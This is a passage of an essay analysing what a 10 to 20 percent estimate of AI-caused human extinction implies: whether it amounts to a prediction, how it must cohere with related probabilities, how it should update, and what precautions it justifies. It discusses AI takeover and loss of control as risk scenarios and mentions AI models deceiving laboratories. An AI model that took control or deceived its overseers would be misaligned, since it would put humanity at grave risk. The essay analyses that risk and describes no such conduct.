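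Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain such judgements as a trade-off between being right and being informative, since a more specific answer is usually less probable. In their example, Latif has offers from four law schools and, going by past applicants, the chances are 38 percent that he will choose Yale, 30 percent Harvard, 20 percent Stanford and 12 percent NYU. "Yale" and the more cautious "Yale or Harvard" are both good guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange one, although at 62 percent it is much more probable than "Yale". Their rule is that a guess should not leave out an option while including a less probable one. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, gives a similar case from experimental work on guessing, in which five horses have chances of 40, 38, 18, 3 and 1 percent of winning a race and "the third or the fifth" is a terrible guess.

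But if the question is only whether Latif will go to Yale, there are just two options, and "no" is the better guess. Holguín gives another example of this shift. Suppose James Bond is in London with probability 40 percent, and in Berlin, Frankfurt or Munich with probability 20 percent each. Asked where they think he is, people would say London if the question was about the city, but Germany, at 60 percent, if it was about the country. The evidence is the same for both questions, which differ only in how they divide the possibilities. Holguín admits that the account has a drawback. Anyone who gave those two answers in a row would sound as if they thought London was in Germany, so if the account is right, speakers must be largely unaware of how their own word "think" works.

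It does make the lottery paradox less troubling. The minister's best guess about any single dam is that it will hold, while the best guess about how many of the ten will fail is one, which has a probability of about 35 percent, against 20 percent for none. These guesses don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

Estimates about AI work like the Bond case. If the question is whether AI will wipe out humanity, a 15 percent estimate makes "no" the more likely answer, at 85 percent. But if the question is what will become of people and AI, that 85 percent covers many different futures. For example, progress might stall, governments might ban the most capable systems, or AI might become an ordinary tool. If there are ten such futures and all are equally likely, each gets 8.5 percent, and catastrophe is the most likely single outcome at 15 percent. With a 20 percent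 estimate, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if there are at least five equally likely safe futures. With a 10 percent estimate, there must be at least ten.

This doesn't show that Hinton secretly predicts doom. Catastrophe comes out as the most likely outcome only because we divided survival into ten futures and left catastrophe undivided. If we also split catastrophe into two equally likely kinds, say a machine takeover and an engineered virus, each has a probability of 7.5 percent and is less likely than any of the ten safe futures. The credences give no reason to prefer either division, but the subject of the debate does. Huang and Hinton are arguing about whether AI will wipe out humanity, and the best guess of someone who puts the probability at 15 percent is that it won't.

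The critic can fairly claim that much. But Holguín also holds that people don't have to adopt their best guess. Even if one player has 99 of the 100 tickets, "I don't know who will win" is a reasonable reply. So if two people both give AI catastrophe a 15 percent chance, one could think that humanity will survive while the other has no view. When an interviewer pressed Hinton to choose between an optimist and a pessimist, he said "I simply don't know", which sounds like having no view.

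Some philosophers deny that belief requires so little confidence. Clarke argues in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that Hawthorne and his co-authors misread the linguistic evidence, and *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* raises a difficulty about beliefs in "if" statements. Neither view helps the critic of Hinton. If belief requires great confidence, someone who is 85 percent confident that humanity will survive doesn't believe that it will. If belief requires little confidence, they may believe it, but Hawthorne and colleagues insist that such a belief doesn't entitle anyone to assert it. Such a belief is also a poor guide to what the believer will do. Goodman and Holguín (2022) hold in *Thinking and being sure* that what people think and what they are sure of affect how they should act in quite different ways.

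The critic's argument may sound so natural because of neg-raising, which is part of the linguistic evidence in that debate. Neg-raising is linguists' term for the way people hear "I don't think it will rain" as "I think it won't rain". Hinton could truthfully say "I don't think AI will wipe us out", meaning only that he lacks that belief, but his listeners would think he was predicting that we will survive.

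### Saying that it will not happen

*Predicting a global catastrophe*, an internet forum post about forecasts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, treated a pundit who had said 60 percent as right and one who had said 40 percent as wrong. A commenter objected that neither was right or wrong. Another asked whether someone who puts the chance of rolling a six at 16.67 percent, and then rolls a six, has made a wrong prediction. The author replied that predicting an outcome and estimating its probability are different tasks, and that it is possible to succeed at one and fail at the other.

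The author was right that estimating and predicting are different tasks, but this distinction undermines the scoring it was meant to defend. A pundit who says only "40 percent" has given an estimate. To score that as a failure to predict the invasion, the author had to treat it as a prediction of peace, which the pundit never made. Many people grade forecasts this way, by which side of 50 percent they fall on, and the critic does the same with Hinton's estimate.

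Philosophers of language treat predicting as an act, like promising or apologising, and ask when a speaker may perform it. On this view, Hinton would have had to perform that act himself to predict that the catastrophe will not happen. In *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, Benton and Turri (2014) place predicting near the bottom of a scale of commitment. A guess requires no evidence. A prediction requires "proper expectation", which means that the speaker's evidence makes the statement more likely than not and the speaker's credence reflects this. A flat assertion requires knowledge, and a guarantee requires the speaker to know that they know. Speakers who commit themselves more strongly earn more credit if they are right, but they also risk more.

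Hinton easily meets the standard for predicting survival. Meeting it permits him to make that prediction but doesn't mean he has made it. In his reply to Huang, he said that he was not predicting anything specific.

Predicting that something won't happen is a weaker claim than saying that it won't. Cariani, in *On Predicting*, points out that "I predict that she will win, but I don't know that she will" is a sensible remark, while "She will win, but I don't know that she will" is not, because the speaker vouches for something and then admits to having no right to. A high probability doesn't always give a speaker that right. Someone with one ticket in a big lottery can say "I predict that my ticket won't win", but if they have only the odds to go on, they shouldn't flatly say "my ticket will not win". If "will not" is too strong for a ticket with 999 chances in 1,000 of losing, it is certainly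 too strong for an 85 percent estimate that AI won't wipe out humanity.

Benton and Turri are more lenient about some bare statements. During a close election, a pundit asked "whom do you predict will win?" can say "Obama will win" without claiming to know it, and it would be odd to respond "how do you know?". How a statement about the future can ever meet the normal standards for assertion is still an open question, which Santorio (2024) addresses in *Guesses and predictions* by comparing predictions with guesses. So if a panel host asked everyone for their best guess, Hinton could perhaps say "we'll survive" and the audience would understand it as a guess. If a newspaper then printed the remark without the host's question, it would read as an assurance, which someone who sees about one chance in seven that everyone will die has good reason not to give.

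Cariani would relax Benton and Turri's standard. A football fan could properly predict that Spain will win the World Cup if they think Spain is likelier to win than any other single team, even if it isn't likelier to win than all the others combined. By that rule, someone who gives catastrophe a 15 percent chance and divides the other 85 percent equally among ten safe futures could properly predict catastrophe. If the question is only whether the catastrophe will happen, the same person, with the same credences, could properly predict survival. Since a 15 percent credence is compatible with either prediction, holding it doesn't amount to making either one.

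Cariani's account also requires a serious possibility of finding out whether a prediction is true. "A city will never be built here" meets this condition because, although nobody could ever establish that it is true, building a city there would show that it is false. "AI will never wipe out humanity" meets it less clearly. No number of safe years would establish that it is true, and if it were false, nobody could find out, except perhaps during the last days. Cariani regards a prediction as defective when everyone knows that the answer will never be found, as with whether the number of stars is finite. Adding a date fixes the prediction about AI, since people alive in 2050 will know that humanity survived until then. But the critic then has to say which dated prediction Hinton made, and Hinton has not attached a fixed date to his figure.

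The word "prediction" also has a broader use. In a passage that Cariani quotes, Isaac Levi counts any judgement of how probable a future event is as a prediction. In that sense, Hinton predicted that catastrophe has a 10 to 20 percent chance. The critic can conclude from this that "he predicts survival" only by switching from the broad sense to the narrow one.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

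One possible objection is that a scientist should accept or reject a hypothesis, not just give its probability. Regulators and doctors want to hear that a drug is safe, and an expert who answers every question with a percentage can look evasive. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, the scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison takes more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the danger of such mistakes "inductive risk" (Henschen, *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*).

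Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction before they tested it, and whether they had consciously asked the question in that form. Hinton's estimate leaves about an 85 percent chance that AI will not wipe out humanity. By Rudner's standard, that is nowhere near enough for Hinton to accept that it will not, since a manufacturer might hesitate to accept even a batch of belt buckles at 85 percent.

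Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, started from the same observation and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. How serious a mistake is depends on what people use the hypothesis for, and they can use it for many purposes. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus may be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor gets bad advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet does. So the scientist should give each of them the probability and let them decide.

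People also don't have to accept a hypothesis before they can act. Jeffrey imagines a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. That is an 80 percent credence that it will hold, which equals the chance of survival implied by Hinton's higher figure of 20 percent. The skater can decide what to do without settling whether the ice will hold. The skater should go if falling in would be exactly as bad as skating would be good, but should stay on the shore if falling in would be more than four times as bad as skating would be good.

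The people who hear an estimate of AI risk also have different decisions to make. A thirty-year-old deciding whether to pay into a pension can reasonably plan as if humanity will survive, because the money would be useless otherwise. A regulator deciding whether to allow a powerful new system can't make the same assumption. If Hinton announced that humanity will survive, he would do the saver no harm but would badly mislead the regulator, whereas both can use an estimate of 15 percent.

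Rudner had anticipated this position and objected that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p thereby accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. Jeffrey also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

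Jeffrey's reply works for a credence that someone keeps private, because being 85 percent confident doesn't require any belief about one's own confidence. It works less well for Hinton, who said "10 to 20 percent" on television. That was an assertion, and he had to decide whether he was sure enough of the figure to make it. By calling it a wild guess, he told people not to hold it to a high standard. Rudner's objection is a fair reason to ask how Hinton chose the number and whether he should have published it, but it doesn't show that giving the number means accepting that humanity will survive. The estimate and the prediction can also lead to different mistakes. A regulator who hears 15 percent when the evidence supports only 10 will be somewhat too cautious, while one who hears that humanity will survive may stop checking.

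### Likelier, but not asserted

If somebody asks Hinton whether human survival or extinction is more likely, he has to say survival, and it would be evasive to reply that he makes no predictions. But he has not told anyone that AI will not wipe out humanity, so he would not have broken any assurance if it did, and he can't take credit for predicting survival if it doesn't.

His answer would not mean he agrees with people who think the danger is negligible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent also considers survival likelier, but sees a risk 150 times smaller than someone who puts it at 15 percent. If both could answer only yes or no, they would give the same answer, and nobody could tell that they disagreed.

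## What else must someone who gives this estimate believe?

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 15 percent. That estimate limits what they can consistently believe about related questions, such as how likely AI is to take control from people, how great the danger is over ten years, and how dangerous superintelligence would be if somebody built it. Most people would accept these limits immediately, but experts' survey answers don't always stay within them.

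### Wider events, longer periods and separate paths

An event can't be more probable than a wider event that includes it. Anyone who gives extinction caused by AI 15 percent must therefore give at least 15 percent to "AI takes control from people or kills them all". If they give the wider event 20 percent, they must also give 5 percent to a takeover that leaves some people alive.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers break the rule that a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. They asked one random group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked another group how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second question covers fewer cases,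 but its median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first, and its mean was 19.4 percent, compared with 16.2 percent. Nobody answered both questions, so no researcher contradicted themselves, but with 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Perhaps some people thought about losing control only when the question mentioned it.

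By the same rule, a longer horizon can't lower a probability. Someone who gives extinction 15 percent by 2050 can't give it 10 percent by 2100. Grace and colleagues also found an apparent inconsistency in the researchers' combined forecast, which gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance to machines doing every occupation until 2116. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The questions differed in other ways (only the first told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption), but 69 years is a large gap for those differences to explain.

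The overall probability must also equal the sum over the different ways the event could happen. Let C be a catastrophe and S the building of superintelligence within the period. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S),

where P(C | S) is a conditional estimate, the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that somebody builds superintelligence. If S has a probability of 60 percent and catastrophe given S has a probability of 25 percent, that path contributes 15 percent. Less capable AI might also cause a catastrophe, say with a probability of 5 percent if nobody builds superintelligence. That path adds 40 percent of 5, or 2 percentage points, so the total should be 17. Someone who wants to keep the total at 15 has to lower one of the parts.

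Breaking up a total in this way can expose a number that its author doesn't believe. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 percent. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes realising that, since 5 is just under 8 percent of 65, he was predicting that he would be about 92 percent confident that humanity would be all right if such machines existed. He expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided that 5 percent was too low. The arithmetic showed only that his numbers didn't fit his expectations. He could also have made them fit by lowering the 65 percent, or by deciding that his fear would be excessive.

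### The Dutch book argument

The usual defence of these rules goes back to Ramsey, who measured belief by people's choices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. They will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and the same for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $1.02 to get back $1.

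The rule about wider events has a similar defence. The example here is a smaller disaster, because someone must survive to collect on the bets. Suppose a person gives 15 percent to AI killing at least a million people by 2030, but only 10 percent to AI killing at least a thousand. A bookmaker sells them a dollar ticket on the first event for 15 cents and buys from them a dollar ticket on the second for 10 cents. The person has now spent 5 cents more than they received, and they will lose at least that much whatever happens. If AI kills at least a million people, they collect a dollar and owe a dollar. If it kills fewer than a thousand, neither ticket pays. If it kills between a thousand and a million, they owe a dollar and collect nothing.

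The argument also needs a converse, because consistency would be no advantage if consistent people were just as exposed to a guaranteed loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that, roughly, no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the prices obey the rules of probability.

The most obvious objection is that nobody has to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several others. A bookmaker could take the opposite side of every bet and guarantee the inconsistent person a profit, which Hájek calls a Czech book. Money is also an imperfect measure of what people want. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus home might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to make both, whereas the argument assumes that anyone willing to make each bet is willing to make both. The strictest versions of the rules also require certainty about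 every logical truth, so they count someone as inconsistent for being unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem, even if that person hasn't heard that it has been proved.

Ramsey seems to have meant the bookmaker mainly as an illustration. The real fault, he wrote, is that an inconsistent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". A government that gave extinction a 15 percent chance and "takeover or extinction" 10 percent, and acted on those numbers, could end up paying more for a measure that prevents only extinction than for one that prevents both extinction and takeover, which would be a mistake even if nobody exploited the inconsistency.

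This version still assumes that people's credences guide their choices. Christensen tried to drop that assumption in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*. He compared being more confident of P than of "P or Q" with believing P while disbelieving "P or Q", which is a plain logical error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that he removed preferences from the argument completely, but the comparison still shows why the rule about wider events is so hard to give up.

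None of this helps Huang much, because a probability between 0 and 1 can't be inconsistent on its own. To show that Hinton's views are inconsistent, a critic would have to ask him other questions, such as how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

### Yearly risk and quiet years

Estimates over different periods are easier to check against each other when converted to hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the rate is h every year, humanity avoids catastrophe for n years with probability (1 − h)^n, so the probability of catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. A 15 percent probability over 30 years requires h to be about 0.54 percent.

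The table gives the results for that estimate and two others. Hubinger's figure was more than 10 percent within a decade, so the second row is a lower bound for him. The third comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who mentions a 30 percent chance that AI kills everyone within five years in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He describes this view as not extreme in some circles but does not adopt it.

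| Estimate | Rate per year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% within 30 years | 0.54% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 10% within 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 27% |
| 30% within 5 years | 6.9% | 51% | 88% |

A low annual risk also adds up over long periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. A risk of 0.01 percent a year amounts to 0.3 percent over 30 years and 9.5 percent over a thousand.

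If ten years pass without a catastrophe, someone who gave 15 percent over 30 years should give about 10 percent for the remaining 20. The estimate falls even if they haven't learned that AI is safer than they thought, because the annual rate is still 0.54 percent and fewer years are left.

They might also have been unsure of the rate, in which case years without a catastrophe should lower their estimate of it, though perhaps not by much. Suppose again that they are evenly split between a theory with no risk and one with a 30 percent risk, this time over 30 years. At a constant rate, the second theory gave humanity an 89 percent chance of surviving the first ten years, so survival is weak evidence against it. Its probability falls from 50 percent to 47, and the risk for the remaining twenty years is 10.0 percent, compared with 10.3 percent if the rate were known.

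A constant rate suits events that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, but it suits AI badly if the danger begins only when a certain kind of system exists. The forum post *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* (2022) gives a simpler example of a rising rate. India had about 160 nuclear warheads, and the question was whether it would have 200 by the end of 2023. It would have to build about 40 more, one after another, so a forecaster would learn very little from the first few months in which the total stayed below 200.

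If the hazard from AI grows with the square of the time elapsed, ten years without a catastrophe lower a 30-year estimate of 15 percent only to 14.5. If nobody can build the dangerous kind of system for the first twenty years, getting through those years safely doesn't lower the estimate at all. Critch and Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that a natural extinction in the next century is unlikely, because nature has changed little in 10,000 years and we have survived. That record is evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which were a threat the whole time, but not about machines that did not yet exist.

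### What should change the number

People should expect their estimates to change, but not on average. This follows from the sum over separate paths. If E is some future piece of evidence, then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the two credences the person would hold after learning whether E is true, weighted by how likely each result is. Mathematicians use the term martingale for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave the rule its name.

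The rule allows people to predict which way their estimate will probably move. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence is 60 percent likely and would bring a 25 percent risk, with no risk otherwise. Their estimate is now 15 percent, and they should think it 60 percent likely to rise to 25 percent when somebody builds superintelligence. They can't adopt the higher figure now because there is also a 40 percent chance that their estimate will fall to zero. Carlsmith borrows a similar case from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat may be heading for a waterfall that is probably small enough to survive. The people in the boat should worry more when they learn that the waterfall is there, then less once they see that it is small.

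A steady fall can be just as reasonable. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who starts at 15 percent should be almost sure that their estimate will be 14.5 percent after a year. Their expected estimate is still 15 percent, because there is a 0.54 percent chance that the catastrophe happens that year and takes the probability to 100. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that such drifts are normal on forecasting sites, where many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. Lowering p(doom) a little every year therefore doesn't show that the original figure was careless.

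The rule does limit large changes. Carlsmith explains that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will ever grow x times larger. Someone at 15 percent can think there is at most a 50 percent chance that they will ever reach 30 percent, since otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would be above 15. The limit is much tighter for a sceptic at 0.1 percent, who has to be at least 99 percent sure that they will never see evidence that takes them to 10 percent, the bottom of Hinton's range.

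Carlsmith suspects that many people break this rule because their gut reacts only to what is in front of them. He imagines a reader in 2023 who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6, then still in the future, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of doom at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10. Their estimate should already be 42 percent. But if they consult their gut while the model is still far away, they may say 10 percent, then jump to 50 when it arrives exactly as expected. (The later reaction isn't always the better one. Carlsmith grants that people who are afraid of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today because they know they will panic on board.)

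The author should raise the estimate in response to evidence that is more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. AI progress that the author already expected is not a reason to raise it. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds of catastrophe by it gives the new odds. A ratio of 2 would raise a 15 percent estimate to 26 percent, and a ratio of one half would lower it to 8 percent.

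In forecasting, a crux is an earlier question whose answer should change a later forecast, and *CruxBench* (2026) tests how well AI models can find such questions. One crux for AI risk might be whether laboratories will be able to reliably detect deception by their own models by 2030. Suppose the author puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, thinks such detection is 70 percent likely, and would lower the estimate to 9 percent if it happened. They must then raise the estimate to 29 percent if it doesn't happen, so that the average, weighted by likelihood, is still 15. Carlsmith lists other developments that might reassure people, including a long stall in AI progress, a better understanding of how models work internally, and methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

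Someone who gives this estimate must accept that good news should lower it, just as bad news should raise it. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake of counting only one side with a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. A wicked life was taken as proof of the accused's guilt, but so was a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Carlsmith once heard someone worried about AI say that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", and he objected that evidence doesn't work that way. If Hinton considers the arrival of AI agents that talk to each other a reason for more worry, he should have been somewhat reassured while there were none.

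Someone who can't name anything that would change their estimate can still be consistent. The chance of a six on a fair die is one in six until the die lands, and some AI dangers might also give no warning. But an author who believes this has to explain why tests of current systems, progress in controlling them and the conduct of laboratories are all irrelevant to the estimate. Otherwise, readers can fairly suspect that the number was never based on evidence.

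### What the estimate leaves open

A total of 15 or 20 percent doesn't reveal how its author thinks the catastrophe would happen. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build the total from four conditional parts. They ask how likely it is that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p1), that it then takes over the most important decisions (p2), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p3), and, if they don't, that it goes wrong later and can't be corrected (p4). The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human power is then

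p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

Setting all four probabilities to 50 percent gives an estimate of 19 percent. If the AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over, with p3 at 30 percent and p4 at 50 percent, the estimate is 20 percent. If takeover is 80 percent likely but p3 and p4 are only 10 percent each, it is 15 percent. Someone who holds the second set of probabilities should mostly want to know what happens if people lose control. Someone who holds the third expects people to lose control and thinks the result will probably be good. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations and knew of no expert who had estimated all four probabilities.

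The estimate also doesn't imply when a catastrophe would happen. Someone who gives 15 percent over 30 years and assumes the risk is the same every year thinks each year will almost certainly pass safely. Another person could expect the danger to begin in 2045 and give the same total.

Someone who gives this estimate also need not believe that catastrophe is inevitable, even in the worst scenarios. An author might think governments are equally likely to impose strict controls on AI or to do nothing, and put the risk at 5 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. The overall estimate is then 15 percent, but this author may well think that what governments do matters a great deal.

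A person can give an estimate of 15 percent without being confident that those who disagree are wrong. They might give equal weight to an argument for a 29 percent risk and an argument for a 1 percent risk. Hinton's own reasoning gives him a higher figure than the one he states publicly, which makes some allowance for other people's opinions. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and he describes himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. Someone who estimates 15 percent must think that 1 percent is too low on the evidence they have. Hinton made a stronger claim when he said on *Newsnight* that it is silly to say 1 percent. To support it, he would need to show that no reasonable person could reach that figure from the evidence, and his gut feeling of 10 to 20 percent can't show that.

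## What must someone who gives this estimate do?

A passenger who stays off Hinton's bus thinks it will probably arrive safely, but stays off because a crash would be so much worse than walking. The comparison is sound to the extent that people often have good reason to guard against something they don't expect to happen.

The expected-value rule makes this precise by multiplying each loss by its probability. Suppose a precaution costs C and completely removes a risk of losing L, and the loss would otherwise happen with probability p. The expected loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

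p > C / L.

If the passenger would rather walk for an hour a day for ten years than go through the crash, the crash is at least 3,650 times as bad as one hour's walk. The passenger should then walk whenever the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 3,650, and 10 percent is 365 times that threshold. The decision does not change at 50 percent, the point above which the passenger would expect a crash.

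### What a precaution changes

Walking removes the passenger's risk completely, but few measures would do that for AI. A measure that lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to q is worth (p − q) × L, so its value depends on the size of the reduction. The estimate p only sets the maximum reduction, since a 15 percent risk can't fall by more than 15 percentage points.

Gowers writes, for example, that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, say from 15 percent to 14.9, because a thousandth of the world's population is about eight million people. The result would be the same if the risk fell from 2 percent to 1.9. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent and easy to reduce may therefore have more reason to act than someone who thinks it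 is 20 percent and impossible to reduce. Gowers's calculation depends on how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the same reasoning to public spending. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones points out that at that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The same multiplication gives $1.5 million for a 15 percent risk, which most people could never pay. The agencies' figure comes from how people trade money against small risks, so it is unreliable for a risk this large, but it still shows that cost is a weak objection to any measure that works.

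Whether a measure works matters just as much in Jones's model. If s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, the best amount satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption (about 180 for an average American), and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so people should spend a little under 2 percent of their income. With Hinton's risk of 15 percent, the right-hand side is 27 percent, and they should spend about a fifth of their income. If spending doesn't affect the risk, η is zero and they should spend nothing, however high the risk. Jones found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he tried. The exceptions mostly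 combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

An author who gives 15 percent can therefore consistently oppose a safety measure only if they believe it does very little or costs a great deal. By Jones's valuation, a measure that costs every American $1,000 is worth buying if it lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Staying off the bus

Hinton's passenger has an almost risk-free alternative, but every option open to a government has dangers and benefits. For example, one government might put the 30-year risk at 15 percent if laboratories carry on as they are, 10 percent if an international agreement slows them all, and 16 percent if the government restrains only its own laboratories and less careful ones abroad take the lead. The agreement would also delay any medicines that AI might discover. Another government could start from the same 15 percent but think that restraining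 its own laboratories would lower the risk to 12 percent. The two governments would disagree about what to do even though both agree with Hinton about the danger.

The bus comparison leaves out another point Hinton made to the Guardian, as Constantin reported: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." A government that waits can still go ahead later, but it can't undo a loss of control. This favours delay even if going ahead looks slightly better on today's evidence, provided people will learn something useful in the meantime. Jones cites work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible.

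Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose writing did much to start the debate about superintelligence, thinks that not building it is also deadly, since everyone now alive will die of something. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

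Simple arithmetic can lead to such a conclusion. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well and cured disease and ageing. Building it then increases their expected years of life if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. By that standard, Hinton's 15 percent would not rule out building it. But the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, which almost anybody would call monstrous. It also compares building superintelligence now only with never building it, when waiting a few years may be better, as it may be for a patient whose surgeons are improving quickly. Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety and for the smaller value that people may place on very distant years.

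People who care about future generations will also set the limit much lower, because humanity would lose every later generation, not just the 40 years a patient loses if the operation fails. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Hinton's range is several times higher than a few percent. Someone who gives 15 percent and still wants to go ahead for the benefits probably needs values closer to Bostrom's, or a reason to think waiting won't make the technology safer. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and thinks an AI apocalypse might kill him before he is 65, replied that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

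### Is 15 percent a tiny probability?

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a probability by an enormous loss. Their worry is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth, but he keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the rule of maximising expected value, though they disagree about what.

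An estimate of 10 to 20 percent doesn't raise this problem, because the probability isn't tiny. It is close to the chance of rolling a six, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The stakes don't have to be fantastic either. Jones got his result while placing no weight on future generations. Some writers add trillions of possible future people to the loss, which makes the argument more like the mugger's.

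Even if the overall risk is 10 to 20 percent, the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe can be tiny. One researcher's career might lower the risk by only one in a hundred million, which is still worth about 80 lives in expectation. Such a figure is impossible to check and easy to inflate. But the probability is small because many people share the work, as with one voter in a national election, and not because the story is absurd, as in Pascal's mugging.

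### Risks that regulators accept

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Real limits are far stricter. Under American guidance, airliner designers should show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft would happen only about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage, which need not kill anyone outside the plant, is one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year.

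A 15 percent risk over 30 years implies a yearly risk of 0.54 percent, which is 54 times the benchmark for reactor cores. That comparison understates the gap, since even the worst reactor accident would leave nearly everyone alive. Anyone who holds the estimate and thinks AI laboratories should meet the standards of other dangerous industries must therefore conclude that the laboratories fall far short.

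Those may not be the right standards. Regulators can insist on very low risks from reactors and airliners partly because engineers know how to achieve them, and partly because a country that refuses to license one reactor design can use another or burn gas. Patients accept much higher risks from surgery when the disease is worse. They also consent to those risks, whereas people living near a reactor have not, and most of humanity has no say in what AI laboratories build. Anyone who applies Bostrom's surgical standard to AI has to explain who has consented to the risk.

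The response to Covid-19 shows roughly how much a society will give up when it takes a danger seriously. Jones estimates that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by restricting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, and the pandemic was short. But anyone who thinks the response was roughly proportionate and puts the risk from AI at 15 percent would find it hard to argue that AI safety deserves only a small budget.

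### People who give such figures and keep building

Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20, yet both run companies that build AI. Axios reported that many people who discovered such figures in September 2026 asked why anyone was racing towards something its own builders thought could destroy us. The charge is that nobody who believed these numbers would act this way, so the builders must be insincere or reckless.

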